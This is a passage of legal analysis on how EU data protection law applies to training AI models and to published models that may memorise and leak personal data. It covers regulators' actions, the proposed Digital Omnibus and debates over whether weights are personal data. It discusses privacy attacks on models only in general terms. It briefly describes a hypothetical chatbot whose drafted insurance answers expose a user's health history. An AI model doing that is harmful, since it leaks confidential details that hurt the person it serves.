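
The main European actions over AI training have concerned whether companies could use the data at all. None of those described here depended on a model revealing memorised data. People who think the law is adequate need not see this as a weakness, since a model can't leak data that a regulator has kept out of it. But these actions don't show how an authority would apply Articles 25 and 32 to a model that is already public.

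Ireland's Data Protection Commission has done the most work before models are released. It describes its voluntary supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product's design before any processing begins. This timing is sensible because a company can remove a field from a dataset in an afternoon but may have to retrain a finished model to remove the field's influence.

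The regulator's supervision covered about 180 AI products and services, and 72% of its recommendations involved transparency. Its observations also cover legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but have no separate heading for memorisation or security. The figures don't measure how much less the resulting models reveal, which would require testing the models with and without the recommended changes.

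In August 2024, the DPC also asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its Grok model on European users' public posts. X suspended the training, and in September it made the suspension permanent for posts it had collected between May and August. The case ended without a ruling on whether the training was lawful, and the same day the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024.

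The Data Protection Commission's most recent intervention, its statement of 4 December on private messages, may be the strongest evidence for this view. The Commission called training on the messages "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users", and the companies dropped their plans. It objected to the use of the messages, so its objection would have applied even to a model that never repeated any of their text. In practice, though, the companies' commitments not to train on the messages protect people against leakage better than any filter, if the companies keep them.

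These are still only commitments, and the statement doesn't name the companies. The DPC promises to check that the companies keep them and to take further regulatory action if necessary. It secured similar commitments from several companies on health data and other sensitive data, but those talks continue. For training on other data, the DPC reminds people of their right to opt out and encourages them to read the companies' policies, which again leaves much of the work to individuals.

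In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. The authority found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not informed people properly, had no adequate age checks and had failed to notify it of a data breach. That breach came from a software bug that showed some users the titles of other people's chats, so it was not a leak from the model's weights, which is the kind at issue here.

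The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so supporters of strict enforcement can't cite it as evidence. They can still cite the changes OpenAI made in 2023 to get ChatGPT back online in Italy, including better information for users and a way to object to training.

In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025 to stop Meta from training its AI on posts that adults in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sought an urgent injunction against the training, which Meta planned to start on 27 May. After a summary examination, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It took into account that the posts were already public, that Meta had informed users and let them object, and that it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.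 On sensitive data, the court drew on the search engine reasoning that the EDPB now cites. The parties could not appeal further in the urgent proceedings, but the ruling does not bind a court that hears the full case.

One can read the Cologne case as the law working as intended. Meta paused its plans in June 2024 at the DPC's request. When it returned to them in 2025, the DPC listed improvements that included a simpler objection form, filtering of the training data, removal of identifying details and filters on the model's output. The last three bear directly on leakage, and they came about because a regulator asked questions before training started. But noyb threatened to sue over the same plans, arguing that Meta needed people's consent. People who agree that the GDPR is adequate can therefore disagree sharply about what it requires. The Cologne court weighed Meta's measures without a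 test of what the finished model would reproduce, which nobody could have run before training.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, while regulators were working out how to apply these rules, the European Commission proposed changing them through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act are already in force, but those to the GDPR still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states.

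The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. EAIF (2026), commenting on the proposal, summarises the conditions as the usual balancing test, stronger safeguards, data minimisation and a right to object that a company could not override. The Commission's draft also addressed leakage by listing a safeguard to "protect against non-disclosure of residually retained data" in a model, where "non-disclosure" is presumably a mistake for "disclosure".

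The member states explicitly opposed the new article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position, they had accepted a version of the article, now numbered 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, describes the text in detail.

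| Point | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI | Possible, but no article mentions AI | Express confirmation in Article 88c | Express confirmation in Article 88bis |
| Objection to training | The company may refuse on compelling grounds | The company may not refuse | Article 21, the existing right, applies |
| Sensitive data that remains in training data | Unlawful without an existing exception | New exception, with safeguards | New exception for incidental remnants, with safeguards |
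| Definition of personal data | Any information on an identifiable person | Narrower | Unchanged, but with a new article on pseudonymised data |
| Report of a breach to the authority | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, if a high risk is likely | Within 96 hours, if a high risk is likely |

The Council's public reasons are mainly economic. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government held the Council's presidency, as expecting the measures to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The Council also presents the AI provision as a clarification. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes that case more fully. It argues that companies already use legitimate interest for training, but that doubts about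 whether this is allowed have held back European developers, and that an express rule would remove much of the uncertainty.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". It argues that processing in the context of AI would become lawful automatically, even for decades-old data about people who were never the company's customers. The Council did add references to the right to object in Article 21 and to the general duty of compliance in Article 24, but noyb points out that both apply anyway. It concludes that Article 88bis requires no material safeguards.

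KIberblick, however, argues that companies would still have to carry out the balancing test, because Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains it. That seems the better reading of the wording, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. EDRi's version of the objection is that people could treat the article as creating a "presumption of legality". An authority could still rule against Anna's company, but it would have to explain why her interests outweigh an interest that the EU's legislators had just specifically approved.

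noyb is largely right about the added references. Article 21 already covers processing based on legitimate interest. KIberblick reports that the Council would apply it to AI processing on any legal basis, which is a modest extension. Compared with the Commission's proposal, however, the Council's version is weaker, because a company could again refuse an objection if it had compelling grounds. If noyb is also right that the article contains no material safeguards, the Commission's clause on data retained in models has gone as well.

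Part of noyb's argument supports this view. If existing duties apply to AI whether or not Article 88bis mentions them, so do the duties of minimisation, design, security and impact assessment. Anna's company would still have to remove the data it doesn't need and protect what it keeps. But the balancing test would probably weaken, and with it the company's incentive to do more about memorisation than the law requires.

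The exception for sensitive data could have more effect on published models than Article 88bis. As KIberblick describes it, the exception covers only data that ends up in the training material incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. An output filter might keep the data out of a query service's answers, but it wouldn't help a company that publishes the weights, because third parties would receive whatever the weights contain. Read strictly, the rule would prevent a company from publishing a model once it knows that the weights contain someone's diagnosis. A company that doesn't look for such data may never find any, so the rule's effect depends heavily on whether regulators treat looking as part of the duty.

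The change to breach reporting has drawn less criticism. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the higher threshold and longer deadline in their joint opinion of February 2026, but saw no need for a special rule on AI training. They may be right that authorities receive too many trivial reports. But authorities need information to enforce the law, and under the new threshold a company that found a moderately serious leak from its model would no longer have to tell them.

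The Commission also proposed relaxing the duty to inform people when they have a simple relationship with a business and probably know the essentials already. The exception would not apply if the business passes the data to others or if the processing is likely to be high-risk, so it should not help a company that publishes a model containing personal data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a response to an early Council draft, still included changes to transparency duties among the provisions it wanted deleted. KIberblick reports that the Council would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though how much easier is unclear from the announcement.

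Council members objected for different reasons. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify their use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR has always avoided rules for particular technologies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, lists Germany, Austria and Estonia as voting against the final position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. If Germany did vote against it, that would not show much sympathy for noyb's case, since Germany had pressed for wider exemptions from the GDPR.

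The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then. Its two lead negotiators must work through over 1,500 amendments and disagree about the purpose of the reform. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand told a consumer group's event that she would accept no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will not have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. A joint committee draft in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). If Anna's company starts training in June 2027, it will probably do so under the current rules.

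## The view that the duties record effort but leave the data in the model

Some lawyers and campaigners doubt that compliance does much to change what a model retains. In July 2026, Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, analysed the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping and concluded that a developer who follows them ends up with "a defensible record of diligence", which may or may not mean less intrusion on people's privacy. The firm, which advises businesses, objects that the requirements assume developers can know or undo things the EDPB admits they can't, not that the rules are too soft.

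This criticism doesn't fit Anna's own company well, because the company has her letter on file and knows how to reach her. Suppose that Anna also once posted on a public cycling forum, under a nickname, that her illness had forced her to give up riding. A crawler run by an AI developer she has never heard of copies the page.

### What a developer knows about scraped data

The EDPB distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows criteria such as a language or a topic, from untargeted scraping, in which the program follows every link it finds. Untargeted scraping can start from a short list of addresses and grow to cover a large portion of the internet, and the developer may have little idea whose data it has collected. In its draft, the EDPB acknowledges that it is "not obvious" how such a developer can meet the principle of accountability, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate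 that they comply, but says that the developer must still meet it.

Privacy World objects that the measures the EDPB wants before collection, such as precise criteria and filters for certain categories of data, depend on knowledge the developer only gets afterwards. A developer can tell its crawler to skip patients' forums, but it has no reason to skip a cycling forum like the one where Anna's diagnosis appears in a thread about handlebars.

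This fairly describes the moment of collection, but training comes later. By then the developer has a copy of every page and can search the copies for health information, although it will miss some. Its ignorance is also partly its own choice, because it decides how much to collect. The EDPB suggests that narrowing the collection may be crucial to showing that the processing is necessary, so a developer that follows every link should have to explain why a smaller collection wouldn't be enough.

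The firm next criticises the public notice that replaces individual ones when those would take disproportionate effort. Privacy World describes it as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". It gives no figures, and a few people do have reasons to read these notices, including regulators, journalists and organisations such as noyb that bring complaints. But for the notice to reach Anna, she would have to hear of the developer, find its website, recognise the forum in a list of sources and remember what she wrote there. The EDPB acknowledges that even people who know that someone will scrape their data have difficulty putting it out of reach.

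The draft also leaves out data brokers who scrape the web and sell the results without training models themselves. EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, argued in October 2026 that this could mean nobody takes the recommended steps before collection. The GDPR still applies to brokers, and a developer who buys their data is responsible for its own use of it, but can only clean it up after someone else has decided how to collect it. EPIC also wants the EDPB to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is unlawful, which in its view is nearly always. Squire Patton Boggs asks, more modestly, for clarity about the standard developers have to meet.

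### Hiding data and removing it

The firm's technical criticism is the most important one for released models, and it applies to Anna's company as well as to the crawler. Safeguards count in the balancing test because they reduce the effect on people. According to Privacy World, filters on a model's answers don't reduce that effect, because they only keep the data out of the answers and leave it in the weights. A regulator that accepts them anyway is weighing people's interests against the developer's effort.

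Suppose the developer runs a query service with a filter that blocks any answer linking a person to an illness. Someone who asks about Anna's nickname gets a refusal. But the filter doesn't change the weights, so the model may still output Anna's post if someone words the question in a way the filter doesn't recognise.

I think the firm is right about the weights but overstates what follows from that. The draft tells developers to consider how likely harmful consequences are, given the measures in place. If a filter stops 99 attempts out of 100, fewer strangers read about Anna's illness, and that benefits her even though the model still retains the post. But the benefit lasts only while the provider controls every route to the model, so a developer that publishes the weights should get no credit for a filter that users can leave out.

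The EDPB's examples don't draw this line. In one, a developer trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves. The developer respects copyright, takes measures against memorisation and regurgitation, restricts problematic output "through technical or contractual measures", helps people exercise their rights and lists its sources. The EDPB thinks the balancing test may generally be met here. The example doesn't specify whether the developer publishes the weights, although a contractual restriction does little to stop someone who downloads them and ignores the licence. In another example, a company collects voice recordings for a voice generator without any additional protection, and cannot rely on legitimate interest. The two examples show that safeguards matter, but not how much leakage would be too much.

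### Whether a model is like a search engine

The same removal problem arises in a dispute about sensitive data. Anna has not consented to the developer's use of her health data, so the developer might rely on *GC and Others*, the search engine case that the EDPB thinks can be relevant to scraping.

Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage that referred to a local politician's intimate relationship with a mayor, and others to news reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, and the French regulator closed the complaints. France's highest administrative court then asked the Court of Justice whether the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied to search engines at all. If the prohibition applied in full and in advance, Google would have had to check every page for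 sensitive information before indexing it.

The CJEU ruled in September 2019 that the prohibition applies to search engines as it does to every other controller. But it held that a search engine is responsible for displaying a link, not for the sensitive data on someone else's page. The prohibition therefore takes effect when the operator examines a person's request to remove a link, under the supervision of the national authorities. The reasoning had critics before anyone applied it to AI. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) objected that nobody had ever said which exception Google was relying on.

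The EDPB offers AI developers an exemption only if they collect sensitive data incidentally and take measures against spreading it, their activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, and it was difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data there was. White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* quotes Gwendal Le Grand, deputy head of the EDPB's secretariat, as saying that incidental collection is "not unlawful" on these terms.

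Privacy World replies that the Court could be flexible because a search engine can always undo the harm to one person by removing the link, and the person can check that it is gone. A developer can't yet reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, so in the firm's view the EDPB has adopted the same flexibility without the justification the Court had for it.

The judgment gives a different reason, which is that the operator's responsibility comes from displaying links. The firm's reading is still a reasonable inference, since checking a request protects people only if the operator can then act on it.

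The comparison is closer than the critics allow in one respect. When Google removes a link from the results for someone's name, the page stays online and other search terms may still lead to it, so removing a link is a kind of output filter. A query service that blocks answers about Anna does something similar, though less reliably, because the provider can't try every possible way of asking about her. The comparison fails for published weights, because the Court's solution depends on an operator who can act on Anna's request, and there is no operator between the user and the model.

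The Cologne court that let Meta train on public posts in May 2025 used search engine reasoning too. According to Freshfields (2025), a law firm, the court considered that the training was aimed at general patterns rather than individuals, so people whose sensitive data others had posted would have to request its removal. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges thought, without being entirely sure, that the prohibition needed "activation" by a request to take the data out of the post or the training dataset. Both kinds of removal work well if they happen before training. If Anna's brother had described her illness on Facebook and she found out only a year later, after the model had been trained, her request would keep the post out of the next model but wouldn't remove what the existing one had learned from it.

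Under the EDPB's 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interest, data can count as sensitive if someone could objectively infer sensitive information from it, whatever the controller intends. The legal scholar Douwe Korff told the EDPB that this was not clear enough, including for data scraped to train AI (Korff, 2024). In the scraping draft, the developer's intention doesn't change whether Anna's post is health data, but it does affect how strictly the prohibition applies. The two positions are compatible, but together they could favour a developer who never checked for sensitive data. The EDPB tries to prevent that by requiring developers to filter before collection and to delete sensitive data as soon as they identify it.

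### Gaps in the law around the GDPR

Korff returned to the subject in October 2026 in a 78-page paper, *The (ab)use of personal and supposedly anonymised data to train AI models*. Lawgent, the Swedish law firm that commissioned the paper, lists its conclusions in a summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). Korff is less critical of the GDPR than Squire Patton Boggs is. He argues that the GDPR, as the courts and regulators interpret it, already sets strict limits on automated decisions made with AI. The gaps he identifies are mostly in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems and models, and in the plans to amend the GDPR.

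He finds the AI Act useful but heavily dependent on enforcement. He sees no justification for its exemptions for national security, military uses, justice and home affairs, and research and commercial testing before a product reaches the market. He also criticises Article 10, on training data, because its exceptions weaken purpose limitation (the rule against reusing data for incompatible purposes) and the rules on sensitive data where people need them most.

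The testing exemption matters for published models because before release a developer can still change what the weights contain. But an exemption from the AI Act doesn't exempt anyone from the GDPR. If Anna's company trains a model on her letter and tests it internally for six months, the company may avoid the AI Act's additional scrutiny during that time, but it still needs a legal basis, a security plan and possibly an impact assessment.

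Korff concludes by warning about the proposed narrower definition of personal data. He welcomes its withdrawal but thinks attempts to revive it continue, and that the definition would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. A developer whose model fell outside the definition wouldn't even need the record of diligence that Squire Patton Boggs describes.

### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

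In *Beyond Disclosure* (November 2026), KC, Neekhra and colleagues argue that harm can occur even when each company handles its own part properly. They call such harm compositional and define it by three conditions: each step is lawful in itself; removing any one step would have prevented the harm; and the steps together carry information out of the setting in which a person shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person.

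Their main example concerns a cancer survivor whose national law allows people not to declare a past diagnosis to an insurer. She switches on a chatbot's memory feature and tells it that she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The answers it drafts leave out the cancer, but they bring up her routine check-ups at a hospital and put a gap in her working life down to her health. She submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates her as a higher risk.

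The chatbot's operator would assess whether its memory store is secure, and the insurer would assess whether its software is accurate and unbiased. Neither would look at what led the customer to write her answers. If she contested the decision, a review would trace it to those answers.

The example concerns notes that a chatbot keeps for one user, which that user can usually inspect and delete, rather than data retained in weights. The paper is a legal argument without experiments, and leaves open which combinations cause the most serious harm in practice. The lawfulness of each step is also debatable. KC and colleagues consider the objection that reusing health information shared in confidence to fill in an insurance form already breaches purpose limitation, but reply that a purpose as broad as "personalised assistance" would cover this reuse. A regulator might well reject so broad a purpose.

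Still, the argument adds to the debate about published models, because even a careful, honest impact assessment can miss a privacy risk. Suppose the developer's model links Anna's nickname to her illness, and her cycling club's website lists the nickname beside her real name. Neither fact alone tells a stranger much, but together they reveal her diagnosis. The GDPR's definition of personal data covers combinations like this, but an assessment by either the club or the developer could miss this one, because the club doesn't know what the model retains and the developer may not know about the club.

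*Updating purpose limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes regulating the trained model and the context in which people use it, whether or not the model contains personal data. Under such a rule, a company could not freely turn a model built for customer service into a tool for assessing insurance applicants. The rule would address some harms that the duties on training data miss, but it would need new legislation and would be hard to enforce against people who download the weights.

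### What the duties can change

The case against compliance is weakest for measures applied before training, because a model can't memorise a post that the developer has already deleted. Squire Patton Boggs lists excluded sources, filtered data and monitored outputs together as things a developer can document, but monitoring outputs can't reduce what the weights contain, as excluding a source can.

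Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is between deletion and a filter. If five other websites had copied Anna's post, removing the copies should make the model less likely to memorise it. But *Generative AI and data protection* points out that memorisation still occurs after partial deduplication and larger models memorise more.

Another reply is that law often works through duties of care. A hospital has to follow proper procedures, and a patient's death doesn't by itself prove that it failed to. Privacy World accepts this, and mainly wants the EDPB to admit that it is setting this kind of standard. If the law required a result, Anna could win a case by showing that her diagnosis came out of the model. If it requires care, the developer can answer that it took reasonable precautions, and the dispute is then about its records. The firm also worries that developers may spend money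 on documentation instead of collecting less data.

For sensitive data, the EDPB asks for more than records. A developer who relies on the search engine reasoning has to prevent extraction, provide assurance that the model resists privacy attacks to the current state-of-the-art standard, and test it. Once the model is in use, the developer must monitor its outputs, regularly verify that the measures work, and be able to demonstrate that they are effective. If a well-known attack could extract diagnoses from the model, it would presumably fail this standard however thoroughly the developer had documented its efforts. But the draft sets no threshold for effectiveness, and these requirements appear in its discussion of sensitive data, so it is less clear what a developer would have to prove about Anna's address.

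### What evidence would settle the question

Neither side has shown how compliance affects leakage. Squire Patton Boggs and KC and colleagues both argue from legal texts, and the Irish regulator's figures are counts of recommendations.

Researchers could test this view by training the same model twice on the same letters, once with the measures a careful company would adopt and once without them. Before training, they could add 200 invented letters, each with a made-up customer and illness, and later run the same attacks on both models. If the attacks recovered 40 of the invented illnesses from the ordinary model and 4 from the careful one, the measures would have prevented most of the leakage in that test. The researchers should also report which four illnesses were recovered, because the average leakage can be low even if all the remaining leaks concern people with rare conditions.

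That would show that the measures work, but not that the GDPR leads companies to adopt them. Regulators are well placed to investigate whether it does. When the Data Protection Commission recommends changes to a planned model, it could ask the company for leakage tests on versions built with and without those changes, and publish the combined results without naming anyone. Researchers could also compare released models whose developers thoroughly documented their compliance with models whose developers did not. They would have to match the models by size, because large companies tend to have larger legal departments and larger models, and larger models retain more. If thorough documentation were unrelated to leakage, the critics would have good evidence that compliance mainly produces records.

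## Opposed views on whether a model is itself personal data

Several of the GDPR's duties apply to a published model only if its weights contain personal data. If they do, Anna's company discloses data about her whenever someone downloads the file, and the company needs a legal basis for publishing as well as for training. Anna could exercise her rights over the model as well as the archive of letters. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR covers the training but does not apply again until someone uses the model to produce text about a person.

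Veale and colleagues argued in 2018, before today's chatbots existed, that a model can be personal data. Companies at the time mostly thought of trained models as intellectual property.

### From a leaky model to pseudonymised data

Their argument starts from two collections of data: the training data, which an outsider doesn't have, and what the outsider already knows about some of the same people. Suppose a marketing firm has a list of 500 names and towns, including Anna's, and obtains the letter-writing model. It prompts the model with each name and town and records the answers. If the answers include illnesses, and these are correct more often for people whose letters were in the training data, the firm has added health information from the letters to its list.

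Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information kept separately. A hospital produces it by replacing patients' names with numbers and storing the list that matches them elsewhere. The numbered records are still personal data. Veale and colleagues compare the model to the numbered records and the marketing firm's list to the hospital's list. On this analogy, the model is personal data in the firm's hands if the firm has both the model and its list and the attack works.

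After a release, whoever holds the model usually does not hold the key needed to link its contents to a person. The argument that the model is still personal data then relies on *Breyer* (2016), a Court of Justice case about the changing IP addresses that websites log. The Court held that such an address can be personal data for a website's operator even though only the visitor's internet provider can match it to a name, as long as the operator has legal means of getting the match. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

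The argument needs a further step for membership inference, because it recovers nothing that Anna wrote. In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a candidate's exam answers, the Court held that "any information" isn't limited to sensitive or private matters, and that information can relate to someone by its content, purpose or effect. On that reading, the fact that Anna's letter was in the training data is personal data, however trivial.

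Some scholars think the Court has already stretched the definition too far. Nadezhda Purtova has argued that even weather data could become personal if a "smart city" used it to profile people's behaviour. Veale and colleagues don't need a definition that broad, because their claim covers only information that an attack can recover about people in the training data. They therefore expect it to survive some tightening of the law. In 2018 they knew of no such attack outside research, and thought it unclear how well the attacks would work in practice.

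Training records can be recovered from some models without an attack. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, sorts new cases by comparing them with selected training records. These are stored in the model, so anyone who publishes a model trained on personal records also publishes some of those records.

### What people's rights over a model would be worth

Having argued that the GDPR can apply to a model, Veale and colleagues went through the rights that would follow and were unenthusiastic about most of them. Anna could hardly demand a copy of the whole model, because that might expose everyone else in it. Nor could the company easily pick out the part that concerns her. (A voice recognition model trained on one person is an exception.)

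They saw more value in the right to know where data comes from and where it goes. A firm that receives a model containing personal data usually can't contact the people concerned, so it would probably have to rely on a public notice. Firms would therefore publish where they got their models, and researchers could map the trade in models, which is otherwise hard to see.

Erasure looked less promising. A company can retrain the model without Anna's letter, which is slow and expensive, or alter the finished model, but in 2018 there were hardly any usable methods for doing that. Veale and colleagues added that removing one person's data usually changes little in the patterns a model has learned, so the right would be more useful if many people exercised it together. That is true of patterns such as the way customers open a complaint, but much less true of memorised sentences. Removing Anna's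 letter may stop the model from repeating a sentence she wants kept private.

If a model is personal data, a literal reading of the right to object could let one person stop a company from using the model at all. Consulting personal data counts as processing it, and because a model isn't organised by person, each query might amount to consulting everyone's data at once. Veale and colleagues thought this possible reading "highly problematic". They pointed out that people can already object when an organisation feeds their data into a model to make a decision about them, which often serves them better.

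The consequences for companies were heavier. If a company passed on a vulnerable model without a legal basis and someone then extracted data from it, the company would probably have both committed a data breach and violated its security duties. Veale and colleagues called this "relatively shocking", because trading models had seemed a way to avoid trading people's records. The rule against keeping data longer than necessary might also force companies to retire old models or gradually remove the influence of old data from them.

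In the end, Veale and colleagues advised against building the regulation of algorithms on this argument. They found it arbitrary that people's rights should depend on a security flaw, since a model can profile people unfairly without leaking anything. They also expected the flaw to be hard to prove, because an attack may need a second dataset that neither the person nor the regulator has. The first objection matters less for privacy breaches from published models. If the aim is to stop Anna's letter from getting out, it makes sense for the duties to depend on whether the model can leak it.

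### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German city-state's data protection authority, reached the opposite conclusion about language models. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), argues that they store no personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called this conclusion controversial. The idea wasn't entirely new, since Denmark's regulator had compared models to statistical reports in 2023.

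The argument begins with how a language model handles text. Before training, a program cuts all text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The same fragments appear in unrelated words: "ogen" completes both *gelogen* (lied) and *personenbezogen* (personal, as in personal data). Training then adjusts other numbers, which determine how likely each fragment is to come next in a given context, and the name itself is not written anywhere in the model file. After "Mü", the most likely fragment may be "ller" in one sentence and "he", for *Mühe* (effort), in another.

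The Hamburg Commissioner compares this with what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. A vehicle identification number points to a particular car, and through it to the owner, and an exam answer points to the candidate. On this view, tokens and the numbers that connect them have no such targeted link to anyone, so they don't "relate" to a person, and it doesn't matter whether anyone might have the means to identify someone.

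The description of the technology is fair, but the legal conclusion doesn't follow. A customer database also stores Anna's name as numbers that stand for letters, and the same letters appear in recipes. The database contains personal data because of how the letters are arranged. If training has set the weights so that the model reliably completes the opening of Anna's sentence with the name of her illness, the weights have preserved that arrangement in a form that is harder to read.

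The paper anticipates a version of this objection, that weights are like an encrypted file. It replies that encryption is reversible, whereas no key restores the full training data from a model. That's true, but the GDPR applies to any personal data that survives, even if the rest of the dataset is lost. If a fire destroyed all but three letters in the company's archive, those three would still be personal data.

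The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) answered the theory within days and described the prompt as the key. In its view, whether someone is reasonably likely to use a particular prompt depends on the application. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) has also moved away from Hamburg's premise. When the BfDI (2025) opened a consultation on AI models, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data "verbatim and meaningfully".

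Hamburg's stronger argument is that a language model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, just as a novelist can invent a character who turns out to exist. An accurate output therefore doesn't prove that the model retained the information. But if models name Anna's illness only when her letter was in their training data, coincidence is a poor explanation.

Verbatim extraction therefore disproves the claim that language models never store personal data, but it doesn't show that all of them do. The Hamburg Commissioner concedes that models fine-tuned for a specific task sometimes reproduce their training data, and Anna's company is building a fine-tuned model.

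### Whether an attack counts as a reasonable means

Hamburg's other argument applies even if extraction works. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. Hamburg argues that attacks on language models need rare expertise, and that checking whether an output is genuine requires the training data, which developers seldom publish. It notes that one attack's queries cost only $200, but that this figure excludes the researchers' time and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

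The cost argument rests on confusing researchers' task of measuring how much a model has memorised overall, which requires a huge comparison, with a neighbour's task of finding out about Anna, which doesn't. If the model completes a sentence with her town, her parcel and her diagnosis, the neighbour can recognise her from details he already knows. He can't be certain the diagnosis is real, which gives Anna some protection, though perhaps not much if the other details are right.

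*Governing machine learning models*, a reply from Leiden University to Veale and colleagues, also relies heavily on *Breyer*. It argues that Veale and colleagues skipped the requirement that the means of identification be legal. It lists British offences that an attacker might commit, including unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and re-identification under section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The paper concludes that a model isn't personal data if identification is possible only by committing a crime, and that the law should pursue the attacker. It argues that treating the model's owner as a controller of personal data because someone broke in would punish the victim.

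This reasoning suits a query service better than a published model. Someone who downloads open weights and prompts them on a home computer doesn't enter anyone else's system or bypass a safeguard, because the publisher has given the file away. Nor is the publisher the victim of a break-in, since it chose to release the model and could have tested it first.

The re-identification offence in section 171 creates a further difficulty for the paper because it applies to "de-identified personal data". If a model contains only anonymous data, as the paper maintains, it's hard to see how attacking the model could be an offence under that section. For the section to apply, the model would have to contain personal data.

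In the face recognition experiment that Veale and colleagues cite, skilled workers used the reconstructed images to pick people out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. *Governing machine learning models* also argues that the workers identified the people, and the model only helped. It adds that people can read into a model a meaning it doesn't have, as they did with a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background.

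The example is a good warning about classifiers, whose numbers need interpreting, but a sentence that names Anna's illness needs very little interpretation. A human's role in completing the identification can't be decisive, because the GDPR covers people who are identifiable as well as those already identified. Somebody likewise has to match the numbered hospital records to the list.

The Leiden paper favours relying partly on trade secrets rather than extending data protection law. Owners of valuable models have commercial reasons to restrict access, require confidentiality agreements and secure their computers, and according to the paper, owners who do this will usually exceed the GDPR's security requirements. This may protect people while the company keeps the model to itself. But a company that publishes the weights no longer has a secret to protect, so it loses this incentive just when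 Anna needs the protection. The paper also observes that models which keep learning soon make any disclosure obsolete, but a downloaded copy doesn't change unless someone retrains it.

Its concern about scale is harder to dismiss. If the GDPR applied to nearly every model, regulators with limited staff would have to supervise many more models, and people would gain rights they could rarely use. Veale and colleagues' own review of those rights somewhat supports this.

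### Outputs, and models trained unlawfully

In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, people still have rights over the personal data in a chatbot's input and output. If a company's chatbot makes a false statement about Anna, she can ask the company to give her access to that data, correct it or erase it, but she can't direct those requests at the model. By the same logic, an organisation that stores a language model on its own server isn't processing personal data by doing so, though the Commissioner still advises it to add filters against extraction.

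This works reasonably well when one company runs both the model and the chatbot. After an open-weight release, strangers generate the outputs on their own computers. Anna would have to find out who they are and what they asked, and those who use the model for purely personal reasons may be exempt from the GDPR. She can find the company that trained the model on her letter, but on Hamburg's view she has no claim against it over the published file, so her complaint would have to concern the training.

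Hamburg separates the stages in the same way when training was unlawful. Suppose a developer trains a model on letters it had no right to use, and a hospital later adopts the model. The developer has broken the law, and a regulator can act against it. But the violation isn't attributable to the hospital, which may keep using the model as long as it handles its own inputs and outputs properly.

This is partly fair, since the hospital may have had no way of knowing that the letters were used unlawfully. But it also means that unlawfully used letters can become a product that anyone may lawfully buy, which weakens the developer's reason to obey the law. The EDPB expects the hospital to check how the developer obtained the data unless the model is anonymous, so the hospital's position also depends heavily on what the weights contain.

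### When only a few records leak

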